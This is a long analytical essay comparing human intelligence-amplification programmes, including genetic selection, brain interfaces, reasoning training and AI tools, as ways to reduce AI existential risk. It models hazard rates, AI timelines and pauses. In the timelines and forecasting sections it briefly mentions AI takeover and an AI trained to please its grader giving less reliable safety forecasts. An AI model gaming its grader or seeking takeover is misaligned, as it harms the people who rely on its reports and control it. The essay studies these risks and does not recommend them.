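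Chromosome selection would take place earlier than embryo selection. Each parent passes on one chromosome from each of their 23 pairs, or usually a mixture of the two. In an ordinary embryo, good and bad chromosomes largely cancel out. If a laboratory could pick the better of each pair from both parents, the child's predicted ability would be roughly five standard deviations above that of the couple's average embryo, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten embryos. A gain of five standard deviations would be worth about 25 IQ points with the accuracy that Wolfram and colleagues report, or about eight with the twin study's. But Branwen points out that nobody knows how to read the DNA of an egg or sperm without destroying the cell.

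Iterated embryo selection would repeat the whole process. The steps quoted in *Choose the best of your virtual children* are:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
3. Cross the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have accumulated.

Five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add about 36 points at the higher accuracy if each round gained as much as the first. Later rounds would probably gain less, because selection uses up some of the variation. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggested that repeated selection might be the only form of amplification, apart from brain emulation, powerful enough to change the prospects for safe AI much. The EA Forum's entry *Iterated embryo selection* says the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from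 stem cells. Parents may also object, because the laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the child would be less closely related to the couple who raise it.

Gene editing could change an embryo's DNA directly. This needs more knowledge than selection does, because selection can use a score based on variants that sit near the ones affecting the trait, whereas editing has to change the ones that affect it. Each edit adds very little and can damage the cell. Branwen judged that the method couldn't yet handle more than a few edits. Repeated editing of stem cells, with checks between rounds, would let a laboratory discard damaged cells before making an embryo.

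Two other methods avoid some of these problems. Cloning a very able person requires no knowledge of genes, and Branwen thinks it could give gains of three to four standard deviations. But many countries ban it, and he doubts that anyone will use it on a large scale. Building a whole genome from scratch would allow any combination of variants and would cost an estimated $1 billion or less.

### People seven standard deviations above the mean

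In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen aims to create many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. About one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, so probably nobody ever has. He thinks people need roughly that much ability to make advanced AI safe, and he wouldn't aim higher because changing how humans develop carries risks.

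He argues that existing scores, which explain more than 12% of the variance in IQ, are good enough. Rounding that figure down to one ninth and taking the square root gives a correlation of one third, so a genome ten standard deviations above average on the score would raise intelligence by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. He estimates that this much selection would cost very roughly $100,000 and take a few months if a laboratory could make cells divide into egg-like or sperm-like cells that keep growing in culture.

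Fifty points is about 3.3 standard deviations, less than half of seven. The rest would have to come from able parents, better scores or luck. If a group of children averaged 3.3 standard deviations above today's mean and varied about as much as other people, perhaps 40 to 100 in every million would reach seven. This is partly why Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be widely available. He also expects wisdom and creativity to be harder to select for, so some of the children would need to have them by chance.

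The 50 points are uncertain as well. Ten standard deviations of selection would give about 22 points using the twin study's within-family effect, and 67 using the effect that Wolfram and colleagues report. Both figures assume that each favourable variant adds the same amount however many a person already has. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* partly supports this assumption. People three standard deviations above the mean on the score did one to two standard deviations better in adult cognitive and educational outcomes, and the relationship was linear. But no living person is anywhere near ten standard deviations above the mean, so there is no natural evidence of what happens at that level.

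Benson-Tilsen thinks the biggest technical obstacle is epigenetic. Chemical marks on DNA help to control which genes are active, and an embryo needs the right marks to develop healthily. Egg and sperm cells acquire them naturally, but cells that have spent months in a laboratory don't have them. Nobody fully understands which marks are necessary or how to restore them. He captions his table comparing amplification methods "table of made-up numbers", and emphasises this at some length. The table records one informed person's guesses and shouldn't count as evidence for any of the methods.

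With every genetic route, the children must then grow up, which Benson-Tilsen thinks adds 15 to 20 years. A child from an embryo chosen this month could therefore start contributing between about 2042 and 2047. More powerful methods will take longer because they must first be developed. In his survey of the technology as of 2016–17, Branwen put large-scale egg production more than five years away and iterated selection more than ten, and warned that stem-cell research follows no trend that supports reliable forecasts. If iterated selection became safe and legal in 2036, the first children born through it might start contributing between 2052 and 2057.

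### Changing adult brains

Methods that work on adults would avoid this wait and help people who already know the field and can consent for themselves. But a general reason to expect difficulty is what *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls Algernon's law: if evolution could easily have made a change to the brain and didn't, the change probably brought no overall reproductive advantage. The argument has gaps, because people now have resources that weren't available during evolution, such as electronics, and may accept drawbacks that natural selection would have weeded out. For example, a brain that burns more energy was once a serious handicap but hardly matters now that people have a steady supply of food.

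Adult gene editing would insert favourable variants into the cells of a living brain. Getting the editing tools into enough cells is hard, and the tools can damage DNA. Many of the relevant genes act in childhood, so changing them later has less effect. Benson-Tilsen gives an optimistic ceiling of two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That is far more than embryo selection offers today, but nobody has shown that the method works.

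Brain interfaces use electrodes to carry signals between neurons and a machine. Bostrom doubts that they would greatly raise intelligence, according to *SRG 4*, an online reading group's summary of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His reasons are that surgery is risky, that eyes, ears and speech already carry information well, and that the brain probably has other bottlenecks. Copying knowledge directly from one brain to another also looks infeasible to him, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

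Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue than in connecting it to a computer, because neurons can learn to use one another's signals, whereas nobody knows what program the computer should run. One design would add long-distance links between areas of the same brain. It would probably need over a million connections, and current implants provide fewer than 10,000. If the number doubled every two years, closing that gap would take about 13 years. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. Linking two people's brains might need around a hundredth as many connections, so he thinks it is worth trying, though he isn't sure it would improve philosophical thinking.

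Brain emulation would scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer, where it could think faster and be copied many times. Researchers know something about what neurons do within a second, but much less about the slower processes that thinking also needs. Benson-Tilsen expects emulation to take longer than reprogenetics. He also considers it more dangerous, because a partial success could itself be a major step towards advanced AI, and an inaccurate copy might have distorted values. Less developed ideas include transplanting more than 100 million new neurons, and drugs that restore some of adults' childhood ability to learn.

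He thinks adult methods would be slow even though they don't require waiting for children to grow up. Reprogenetics researchers can learn from billions of people who already carry different genes, whereas each adult experiment has to produce its own evidence. A volunteer might need a year to develop new ways of thinking, and then provides a single result, which practice at the tests can distort. Researchers can test a treatment's safety in animals, but they can't measure human-like problem-solving in a mouse. If a method needed eight rounds of experiments lasting two and a half years each, it would take 20 years, as long as raising a child. Running four methods in parallel would improve the chance that one works, but wouldn't make any of them faster.

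These are good reasons to doubt that an adult method will arrive soon, but they don't rule it out. A method that worked after three or four rounds would produce results many years before any genetic route. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably leave reprogenetics to work on an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A smaller budget could sensibly go first to an expert review of whether any of these methods could work, and to better tests for detecting real gains in adults, which would be useful whichever method succeeded.

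### Health and nutrition in childhood

Populations have already improved at intelligence tests without genetic technology. *SRG 4* reports gains of about three IQ points a decade for much of the 20th century, though the trend may be ending. Researchers disagree about the causes, but proposed explanations include better nutrition, less exposure to lead and smaller families.

Benson-Tilsen cares more about producing very smart people than about raising the average, but raising everyone's IQ by three points would nearly double the number of people above 145. Removing lead and poor nutrition is unlikely to raise everyone's IQ equally, because they mostly hold back the children exposed to them. Those children would benefit quickly, but they too would have to grow up before doing research.

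### Training in forecasting and reasoning

The best evidence that a short course improves adults' judgement comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Organisers randomly assigned thousands of volunteers to receive training or not, then scored their predictions about world events. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in each of four years. The course taught people to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates, and watch for common biases.

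The measure was the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Cutting a score of 0.20 by a tenth, to 0.18, is like raising the forecast for an event that happens from 55% to 58%. The gain is small, but the training takes only an hour.

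Cognitive ability and practice also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found further gains from putting forecasters into teams and from grouping the top 2% together. An organisation that needs accurate forecasts soon can therefore gain more by finding people who are already good at forecasting and letting them work together than by training everybody.

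Training can also reduce particular errors of reasoning. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues gave people one session with either an educational computer game or a video. The games cut bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later, and the videos by about 19% at both times. The tests covered the same biases that the session had taught, so these figures may overstate the effect on ordinary decisions.

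*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) later tested training in more realistic conditions. In the study, 290 graduate students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing that it was connected to their training. Those who had already been trained were 19% less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted their first hypothesis. However, students were assigned by course timetable, not at random, and a classroom exercise carries none of the pressure of a real launch.

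Evidence for longer workshops is weaker. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning over several days, surveyed participants before and about a year after its workshops for its *2015 Longitudinal Study*. Participants reported improvements, but without a control group nobody can tell how much came from the workshop and how much from other events that year. People who sign up for such workshops may also have been about to make changes anyway.

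None of these studies followed people into jobs where they made decisions about AI. Forecasters in the tournaments answered questions that would be resolved fairly soon, so they received clear feedback. A civil servant deciding whether to trust a developer's safety case may never learn whether she was right. Until somebody tests training in such jobs, a funder should treat it as a cheap way to improve judgement slightly, and should not assume that it improves safety decisions.

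### AI tools that help people reason

AI tools can reach far more people than courses, and some have shown larger effects. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six events with the help of an AI assistant. Those with a more advanced assistant were 24 to 28% more accurate than a control group whose weaker assistant gave no numerical predictions. The researchers built one advanced assistant to give good forecasting advice and another to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen, and both improved accuracy. The benefit may therefore have come from information or from being made to think further, and the result doesn't show that users could tell good advice from bad. One unusual question also strongly influenced the results.

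Tools can also change beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues With AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Participants' views on that subject became more accurate, but the study didn't test whether they would reason better about other subjects.

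A tool can improve people's work while leaving them less capable. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems. When they later took an exam without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm. Designers who want people to stay competent enough to check AI output have to build tools for that purpose.

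All three studies used models that are now old. Newer ones probably help more with the work itself, as METR's trial on speeding up a training program suggests, but people may also be tempted to hand over more of the thinking to them. When choosing what to build, it works well to start with a task that a particular group does badly, such as noticing where two experts really disagree, and only then ask whether AI could help. Simple software may be enough. A prototype takes weeks or months, and getting officials or researchers to use it for important decisions takes longer.

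### When bots forecast as well as professionals

AI systems can now make the forecasts themselves. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year earlier. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had won the contest before, which is open to both people and machines.

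This greatly weakens the case for training people to produce forecasts. An official who wants a probability for an event next spring can ask a bot, and a 6 to 11% improvement over an untrained person matters little if the bot is as good as a professional. The tournament studies predate these bots, so they didn't measure how much a trained person can improve a bot's answer.

People can still improve the bots' forecasts if they make different mistakes. Suppose a person and a bot are equally accurate. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, averaging their forecasts gives a Brier score 10% lower than either alone, about as much as training achieves. With a correlation of 0.95, the gain is only 2.5%. Forecasters who rely on the same AI models for their research will share more of the bots' mistakes, and so will improve the average less.

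Training could also move to work that the tournaments don't score, such as deciding which questions to ask, noticing when a question leaves out what matters, and acting on the answer. AI systems have improved less at tasks that require judgement, as METR's tests of evaluation design showed. People also need some forecasting skill of their own when the subject is AI, because a system trained to produce answers that its grader rates highly may forecast a new model's safety less reliably than it forecasts an election. Courses could teach this skill by having people check AI forecasts that contain known errors, which would also give the organisers an easy way to measure whether the training works.

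### The programmes compared

The effects in the table can't be ranked directly because they are in different units, and there is no known rate for converting IQ points into percentage improvements in forecasting. The genetic figures use the two within-family effects of 0.15 and 0.45. Lead times for children include about a year for conception and pregnancy.

| Programme | Size of effect | Reach | Lead time | Strength of evidence |
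|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection, best of ten | 2–7 IQ points in theory, less in real clinics | Children of parents who use IVF | 16–21 years | Sibling studies of the scores; no selected child has grown up |
| Selection among 500 embryos | 5–14 points | Couples who can pay for the testing | Unknown development time, then 16–21 years | Calculation only |
| Chromosome selection | About 8–25 points | Similar | Unknown development time, then 16–21 years | Calculation only |
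| Iterated selection or repeated editing | 22–67 points for ten standard deviations of selection | Few families at first | Perhaps over 10 years of development, then 16–21 years | Extrapolation far beyond any living person |
| Adult gene editing | At most 30–45 points | Adult volunteers | Probably decades without a very large programme | One researcher's optimistic ceiling |
| Brain interfaces | Unknown | Adults willing to have brain surgery | Probably decades | Implants exist, but no evidence of higher intelligence |
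| Brain emulation | Unknown, possibly very large | Copies could run wherever there are computers | Longer than reprogenetics, in Benson-Tilsen's view | Speculative |
| Childhood health and nutrition | About 3 points a decade in the past, from all causes | Whole populations | A childhood | Good for the trend, disputed for its causes |
| Forecasting training | 6–11% better accuracy | Anyone with an hour to spare | Weeks | Randomised trials over four years, before bots caught up |
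| Training against bias | 19–32% less bias at first | Students and working adults | Weeks | Two experiments and one classroom field study |
| AI forecasting assistants | 24–28% better accuracy | Anyone with internet access | Days for existing tools, months for new ones | One randomised trial of 991 people, with old models |

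## How does the time left before advanced AI change the comparison?

A child conceived this month could start contributing to research in the 2040s, and the stronger genetic methods don't exist yet. Benson-Tilsen thinks these programmes could still reduce AI risk even if we expect advanced AI before then, because nobody knows when it will arrive, and a slow plan could finish first if it arrives late. The value of that possibility depends on the hazard rate, which here means the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next year, given that it hasn't done so yet.

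### What a five-year head start is worth

*The benefit of intervening sooner* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) models this problem. In the model, researchers develop a way to amplify intelligence, but it has no effect for 20 years while children grow up. The amplified people then work through ten successive stages of alignment research, which take an average of two years each. If they finish before AI causes ruin, they prevent it. The benefit of starting sooner is how much the risk falls if the method is ready in, say, five years instead of ten.

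If the yearly hazard is p, the chance of getting through t years without ruin is (1 − p)^t. If the method is ready in s years, the world must survive those s years and then the 20 years of waiting, which has probability (1 − p)^s × (1 − p)^20.

Each research stage is then a race. Researchers finish stages at an average rate of 0.5 a year, and a stage is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already taken. Ruin arrives at a rate of L = −ln(1 − p), which is the yearly hazard converted to a continuous rate. The researchers win a race with probability 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + L), which equals 1 ÷ (1 + 2L), and they have to win ten in a row. Having the method ready in s1 years rather than s2 therefore lowers the risk by:

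Gain = [(1 − p)^s1 − (1 − p)^s2] × (1 − p)^20 × (1 + 2L)^−10

With a hazard of 5% a year, L is about 0.051. The chance that advanced AI has not yet arrived is 0.774 after five years and 0.599 after ten. Being ready in five years rather than ten therefore gives (0.774 − 0.599) × 0.358 × 0.377, or about 2.4 percentage points.

| Yearly hazard | Even odds of ruin by | Plan finishes first if ready in 5 years | If ready in 10 years | Gain |
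|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Mid-2040 | 10.45% | 8.08% | 2.4 points |
| 10% | Mid-2033 | 1.06% | 0.63% | 0.43 points |
| 20% | Early 2030 | 0.009% | 0.003% | 0.006 points |

Having the method ready in five years instead of ten helps much less when the annual hazard of ruin is higher. Doubling the hazard from 5% to 10% cuts the gain more than fivefold, and doubling it again to 20% cuts the gain nearly seventyfold. The plan takes 40 years on average once the method is ready, so it would finish around 2071 with the earlier method and around 2076 with the later one. The head start makes a difference only if ruin would have come between those dates, and at a 20% hazard ruin almost always comes before 2071.

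The gain also shrinks if AI is very slow to arrive, because ruin is then unlikely in any given five-year period. The gain peaks at about 3.9 percentage points, when the hazard is around 2% a year. Benson-Tilsen's short answer is that each year of head start lowers the risk by a third to a half of a percentage point. That estimate fits a 5% annual hazard well, but it is four to six times too high at 10%.

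### Against a project that delivers in two years

Suppose the same money could instead fund a safety project that takes two years and has some chance of averting ruin for good. Ruin could come during those two years, so the project must avert a share of the remaining risk equal to the gain divided by (1 − p)^2. To match the slow plan's five-year head start, it must cut the chance of ruin by about 2.6% at a 5% hazard, 0.54% at 10% and 0.01% at 20%.

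Few safety projects have a 2.6% chance of averting an existential catastrophe, so the slow plan looks good at a 5% annual hazard. At 20%, a project with one chance in 10,000 is as good as the slow plan. Benson-Tilsen advises people in a desperate position to "play to your outs", meaning to look for the few routes to success, however unlikely, rather than settle for safer gains that wouldn't be enough. But whether amplification is one of the better routes depends on the hazard. At 20% a year, even someone who thinks current alignment research is almost hopeless could find a safety project with better odds than amplification.

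Five years is also a lot to expect from one grant or even one organisation. Speeding up the plan by one year, from six years to five, gains about 0.52 points at a 5% hazard and 0.11 at 10%. To match those gains, the safety project has to cut the chance of ruin by only 0.58% and 0.13% respectively.

The safety project must avert ruin "for good" because ruin in this model is certain unless some plan succeeds. A monitor that restrains the next generation of AI systems but fails on the one after only postpones ruin. The delay would still have some value because it gives slower plans more time to finish.

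### How far to trust the model

A constant hazard simplifies the mathematics, but few people believe in one. Many are unsure whether AI is close or still missing something important. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a 5% hazard and a 20% hazard. The expected gain is the average of the gains under each, about 1.2 points. Averaging the hazards first, to get 12.5%, gives only 0.16 points. A single best guess about the date can badly understate the value of a slow plan, because nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that AI arrives late.

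The assumption that ruin is certain without the plan is easier to correct. If AI has only a 30% chance of causing ruin when it arrives, the capability programme's benefit falls from 2.4 points to 0.7. The safety project's benefit falls in the same proportion, so it needs the same level of success as before to match the programme. People who are optimistic about AI therefore have less reason to fund either, but no new reason to prefer one, unless they are optimistic because they expect safety research to succeed.

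The assumption that amplified people eventually succeed matters more to the comparison because it favours only the slow plan. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that users of his model should allow for the chance that these people never solve alignment. If the whole chain, from laboratory to finished theory, has a 25% chance of working, the safety project has to cut the chance of ruin by only 0.65% at a 5% hazard, and 0.13% at 10%, to match the slow plan. But amplified people might not need a full theory of alignment. Benson-Tilsen suggests that they could, for example, work out how to keep a stronger ban on AGI in force. If that took five stages of work instead of ten, the slow plan's gain at a 10% hazard would rise from 0.43 to 1.1 percentage points.

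The last assumption is that the timing of ruin is independent of the plan's progress. But AGI might be slow to arrive because minds are hard to understand, and alignment theory would then probably be slow too. If alignment needs 20 stages when the hazard is 5%, the gain falls from 2.4 points to 0.9. If AI advances quickly, it could speed up the laboratory work that reprogenetics needs, but it wouldn't make the children grow up sooner. Amplified people might also raise or lower the hazard themselves.

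### How much time is left?

METR measures progress by the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts. This length, called the time horizon, is the time a skilled person needs for the task. Newsroom America reports that horizons doubled every four months on METR's original plot. The November 2026 update found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. If horizons kept doubling every four months, models would go from tasks that take a person a working week (about 40 hours) to tasks that take a working year (about 2,000 hours) in just under two years.

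Errors in measuring the horizon would hardly change that estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but because the trend is exponential, this would shift the timing by only about five months. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Some of the early growth in horizons was therefore easier to achieve than it looked, but the best models passed that range long ago.

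A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real research. Naam found a gap of 33 to 41 times between METR-based estimates and data from inside AI companies. If horizons on real work were doubling as fast as those on the benchmark, this gap would delay the trend by less than two years. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied, so the gap is widening. One possible reason, from Newsroom America's summary of METR's results, is that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

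METR also found that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and this has changed forecasts more than METR's time horizons have. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly one good enough that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35–65%.

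Others read the evidence similarly but with less confidence. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback should 2027 pass without superintelligence. Reprogenetics alone fails the first test, and many urgent safety projects would fail the second.

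These forecasts shouldn't count as independent pieces of evidence, because they rely heavily on one report about one company, and METR itself is unsure how to interpret much of its evidence. The forecasts also change quickly. Less than three months before the update, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already brought forward the same group's date for automated coding by more than a year in a single quarter.

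Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Most forecasters expected models to reach a three-hour METR horizon, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics until about 2054, but it did so in less than two years.

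Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

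This record is a good reason to distrust slow forecasts made before 2026, but it is weaker evidence about when advanced AI will arrive. Todd blames many of his own early misses on one mistake, giving too much weight to the chance that the faster progress since 2024 would fall back to its earlier rate. If others made the same mistake, their misses amount to one large surprise rather than a dozen separate ones. The forecasts he scored also mostly concern benchmarks and revenue, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

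Toby Ord thinks advanced AI could easily be more than ten years away. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that his median date was 2038 for AI that is able to take over the world and at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. He chose this definition because it marks the deadline for alignment work. He thinks much depends on whether AI researchers can get there through many small improvements or need rare new ideas, which AI hasn't yet shown it can produce. AI proofs of hard theorems don't settle this for him, because he is more impressed by mathematicians who invent new fields, as Claude Shannon did with information theory.

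Ord also expects a delay after AI becomes extremely intelligent. A superintelligence trained in a data centre might resemble a brilliant new graduate, who still needs between six months and 20 years of experience to do various senior jobs well. The delay matters for slow programmes only if a dangerous AI would need that experience too. It might not, since breaking into computers takes less institutional knowledge than running Apple. Ord gave the interview four months before METR's report on Anthropic, so his median might be earlier now. At the time of the interview, he already couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

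Benson-Tilsen objects to being more than about 80% sure that AGI will come within 15 years. He sees no clear case that researchers have already found what they need for general intelligence. Current systems need far more examples than people do, and in his view they rarely produce good new concepts. METR's weak results on judgement fit his doubts. AI's mathematical results count against them, as does the faster progress at Anthropic, unless that progress is not the kind he thinks is missing.

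In his model, the head start has some value even for people who reject his timelines. A constant hazard of 10% a year gives a 79% chance of ruin within 15 years, which is about the level of confidence he objects to, and the head start is then worth 0.43 points. At a hazard of 6% a year, which roughly matches Ord's median if the arrival of advanced AI means ruin, it is worth about 1.8 points.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are harder to convert, because a high chance of ruin soon doesn't determine the hazard afterwards. Suppose there is a 60% chance of ruin in the next two years. If the hazard then stays at that level, the head start is worth practically nothing. But if AI progress stalls after two years, the head start is worth about 1.05 points if the hazard drops to 5%, and about 0.21 points if it drops to 10%. Progress could stall if, for example, growth in computing power slowed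 before AI could take over its own development.

All the evidence above concerns the next few years. The value of a slow plan depends on whether the world reaches the second half of the century with the problem still unsolved, and hardly anybody has evidence about that. The news of late 2026 makes that outcome less likely. Somebody who has halved their estimate of it should also halve the value of the slow plan, but shouldn't treat it as zero. However, the figure of 1 point is generous, and it assumes a programme that is certain to work and gains a full five years. A programme with a 25% chance of success and a gain of one year is worth about 0.06 points. A safety project that delivers quickly would have to be very weak to do worse than that.

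### What a pause would do for slow programmes

Governments or companies could also lengthen the time left by pausing the development of more powerful AI. Suppose a 20-year pause began now and reduced the hazard to zero while it lasted. The world would be certain to survive those 20 years instead of facing a 10% risk each year, so the factor 0.9^20, or about 0.12, drops out of the formula. The gain from the head start would rise about eightfold, from 0.43 to 3.6 points.

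| Length of pause, with a 10% hazard afterwards | Plan finishes first if ready in 5 years | If ready in 10 years | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.4 points |
| 10 years | 3.0% | 1.8% | 1.2 points |
| 20 years | 8.7% | 5.2% | 3.6 points |
| 30 years | 25% | 15% | 10 points |
| 40 years | 64% | 42% | 22 points |

Even a 20-year pause would usually be too short. It would end in late 2046, when the first children from a method ready in 2031 would be about 14. Only a pause of nearly 40 years would give the plan an even chance.

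If AI would otherwise come very soon, the value of a slow programme depends almost entirely on a pause. At a 20% hazard, a 20-year pause raises the gain from 0.006 points to 0.55. Someone who gives such a pause a 10% chance should value the head start at about 0.06 points, nine-tenths of which comes from the possible pause. A funder with short timelines who supports reprogenetics is in effect betting on a pause, and should check whether spending the money on bringing one about would do more.

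Real pauses would be imperfect. If some developers carried on secretly and the hazard fell only to 3%, the gain in the 10% case would be about 1.9 points instead of 3.6. What happens after the pause could matter even more, because chips and ideas might build up during it and let developers race ahead once it ends. If the hazard were 20% from then on, instead of 10%, the gain would fall back to 0.55 points, hardly better than with no pause.

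Ord raises the same worry about stockpiled computing power, and suggests that restrictions could extend to the few companies that make the equipment for producing advanced chips. He prefers a moratorium to a pause, because development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. A moratorium would suit slow programmes better, since nobody can predict when the amplified people will be ready. He thinks a long moratorium might become normal and easier to maintain, though it could also provoke a backlash.

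Ord thinks verification is the main obstacle to an agreement between the United States and China, and that people give up on it too quickly. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union sawed bombers in half and left them on runways for the other side's spy planes to see, a method that took years of thought to devise.

Benson-Tilsen argues that a pause without progress on a lasting solution only delays the danger, because he expects some AI research to continue under any ban. He adds that if there is only one long-term solution, finishing it a year sooner helps as much as making the pause a year longer. In his model, the two are exactly equal as long as the pause ends before the solution can be finished, because either change removes one year of danger.

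But the model assumes that only the slow plan can prevent ruin, so a pause by itself can only postpone it. Some people think today's researchers could prevent ruin if a pause gave them more time. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. That work could start at once and wouldn't need a new generation. An extra year of pause would also help every such project, whereas speeding up reprogenetics by a year would help only that one. And twenty more years of ordinary life for billions of people would be worth a great deal even if ruin followed.

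So Benson-Tilsen's claim is strongest for people who share his pessimism about alignment. For them, a pause of a few years achieves little unless it leads to a longer one, and amplification is one of the few things that could make use of several decades. For everyone else, slow programmes are one of several uses for a pause, and a reason to want a long one. These programmes also have to start early to benefit from a pause, because if nobody works on amplification until a 20-year pause is over, the children will grow up entirely in the dangerous period that follows.

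## Would more capable people reduce the danger or bring it closer?

If AI progress were slow or paused for long enough for a new generation of very capable people to grow up, some of them would work on making AI safe and others would help build it. Whether the programme that produced them lowers the risk depends on its differential effect, which is how much it speeds up protective work compared with dangerous work. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) applies the same idea to technology in general and traces the term in his title to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

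### Two speeds and a calendar

Suppose that, at today's pace, making AI safe would take 30 more years and building advanced AI would take 20. The table shows what happens if a capability programme immediately changes the pace of this work.

| Effect of the programme | Safety ready after | Advanced AI after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 20 years | Safety is 10 years late |
| Both go twice as fast | 15 years | 10 years | Safety is 5 years late |
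| Safety goes 2.5 times as fast, AI 1.2 times | 12 years | About 17 years | Safety is about 5 years early |

Making everyone better at everything isn't enough here, because safety has 1.5 times as much work left as AI and so must speed up more than 1.5 times as much. The required ratio rises the longer the programme takes to have an effect. After 10 years, safety has 20 years of work left and AI has 10, so safety must speed up more than twice as much. After 15 years, the ratio must be more than three. A programme that helps working adults next month therefore needs a much smaller advantage for safety than one whose benefits arrive late.

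Some protective work hardly speeds up when people become more capable. Suppose a law takes 15 years to agree and enforce, however clever its drafters, and advanced AI is 20 years away at today's pace. If a programme to raise human capability doubled the speed of AI development, advanced AI would arrive in 10 years, five years before the law. Any speed-up of more than a third would make the law late. A programme could do harm in this way even if it sped up alignment research as much as AI development.

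Speeding up AI and safety research equally does have one advantage: a halt of fixed length is more likely to be long enough. If governments could halt AI for six years while safety research continued, then at today's pace AI would arrive after 26 years, four years before the safety work was ready. If both went twice as fast, AI would arrive after 16 years and the safety work would be ready after 15. But governments would have to agree on the halt within ten years instead of 20.

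### The reversal test

In the November 2025 essay that he published as tsvibt, Benson-Tilsen argues that amplification would lower the risk from AI. His opening "three-line proof", which he admits is not really a proof, is that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk and the current level of intelligence is very unlikely to be the best one, so raising it would probably help.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, address people who think that raising intelligence would do more harm than good even if the method were medically safe. If those people think that lowering intelligence would also do harm, they have to explain why the present level is better than a higher or lower one. If they can't, they may simply be attached to things as they are. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of Californian electricity customers as evidence that such attachment is common. About 60% of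 customers with very reliable service preferred to keep it, and under 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that others had. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58% preferred to keep it, and under 6% wanted the more reliable one.

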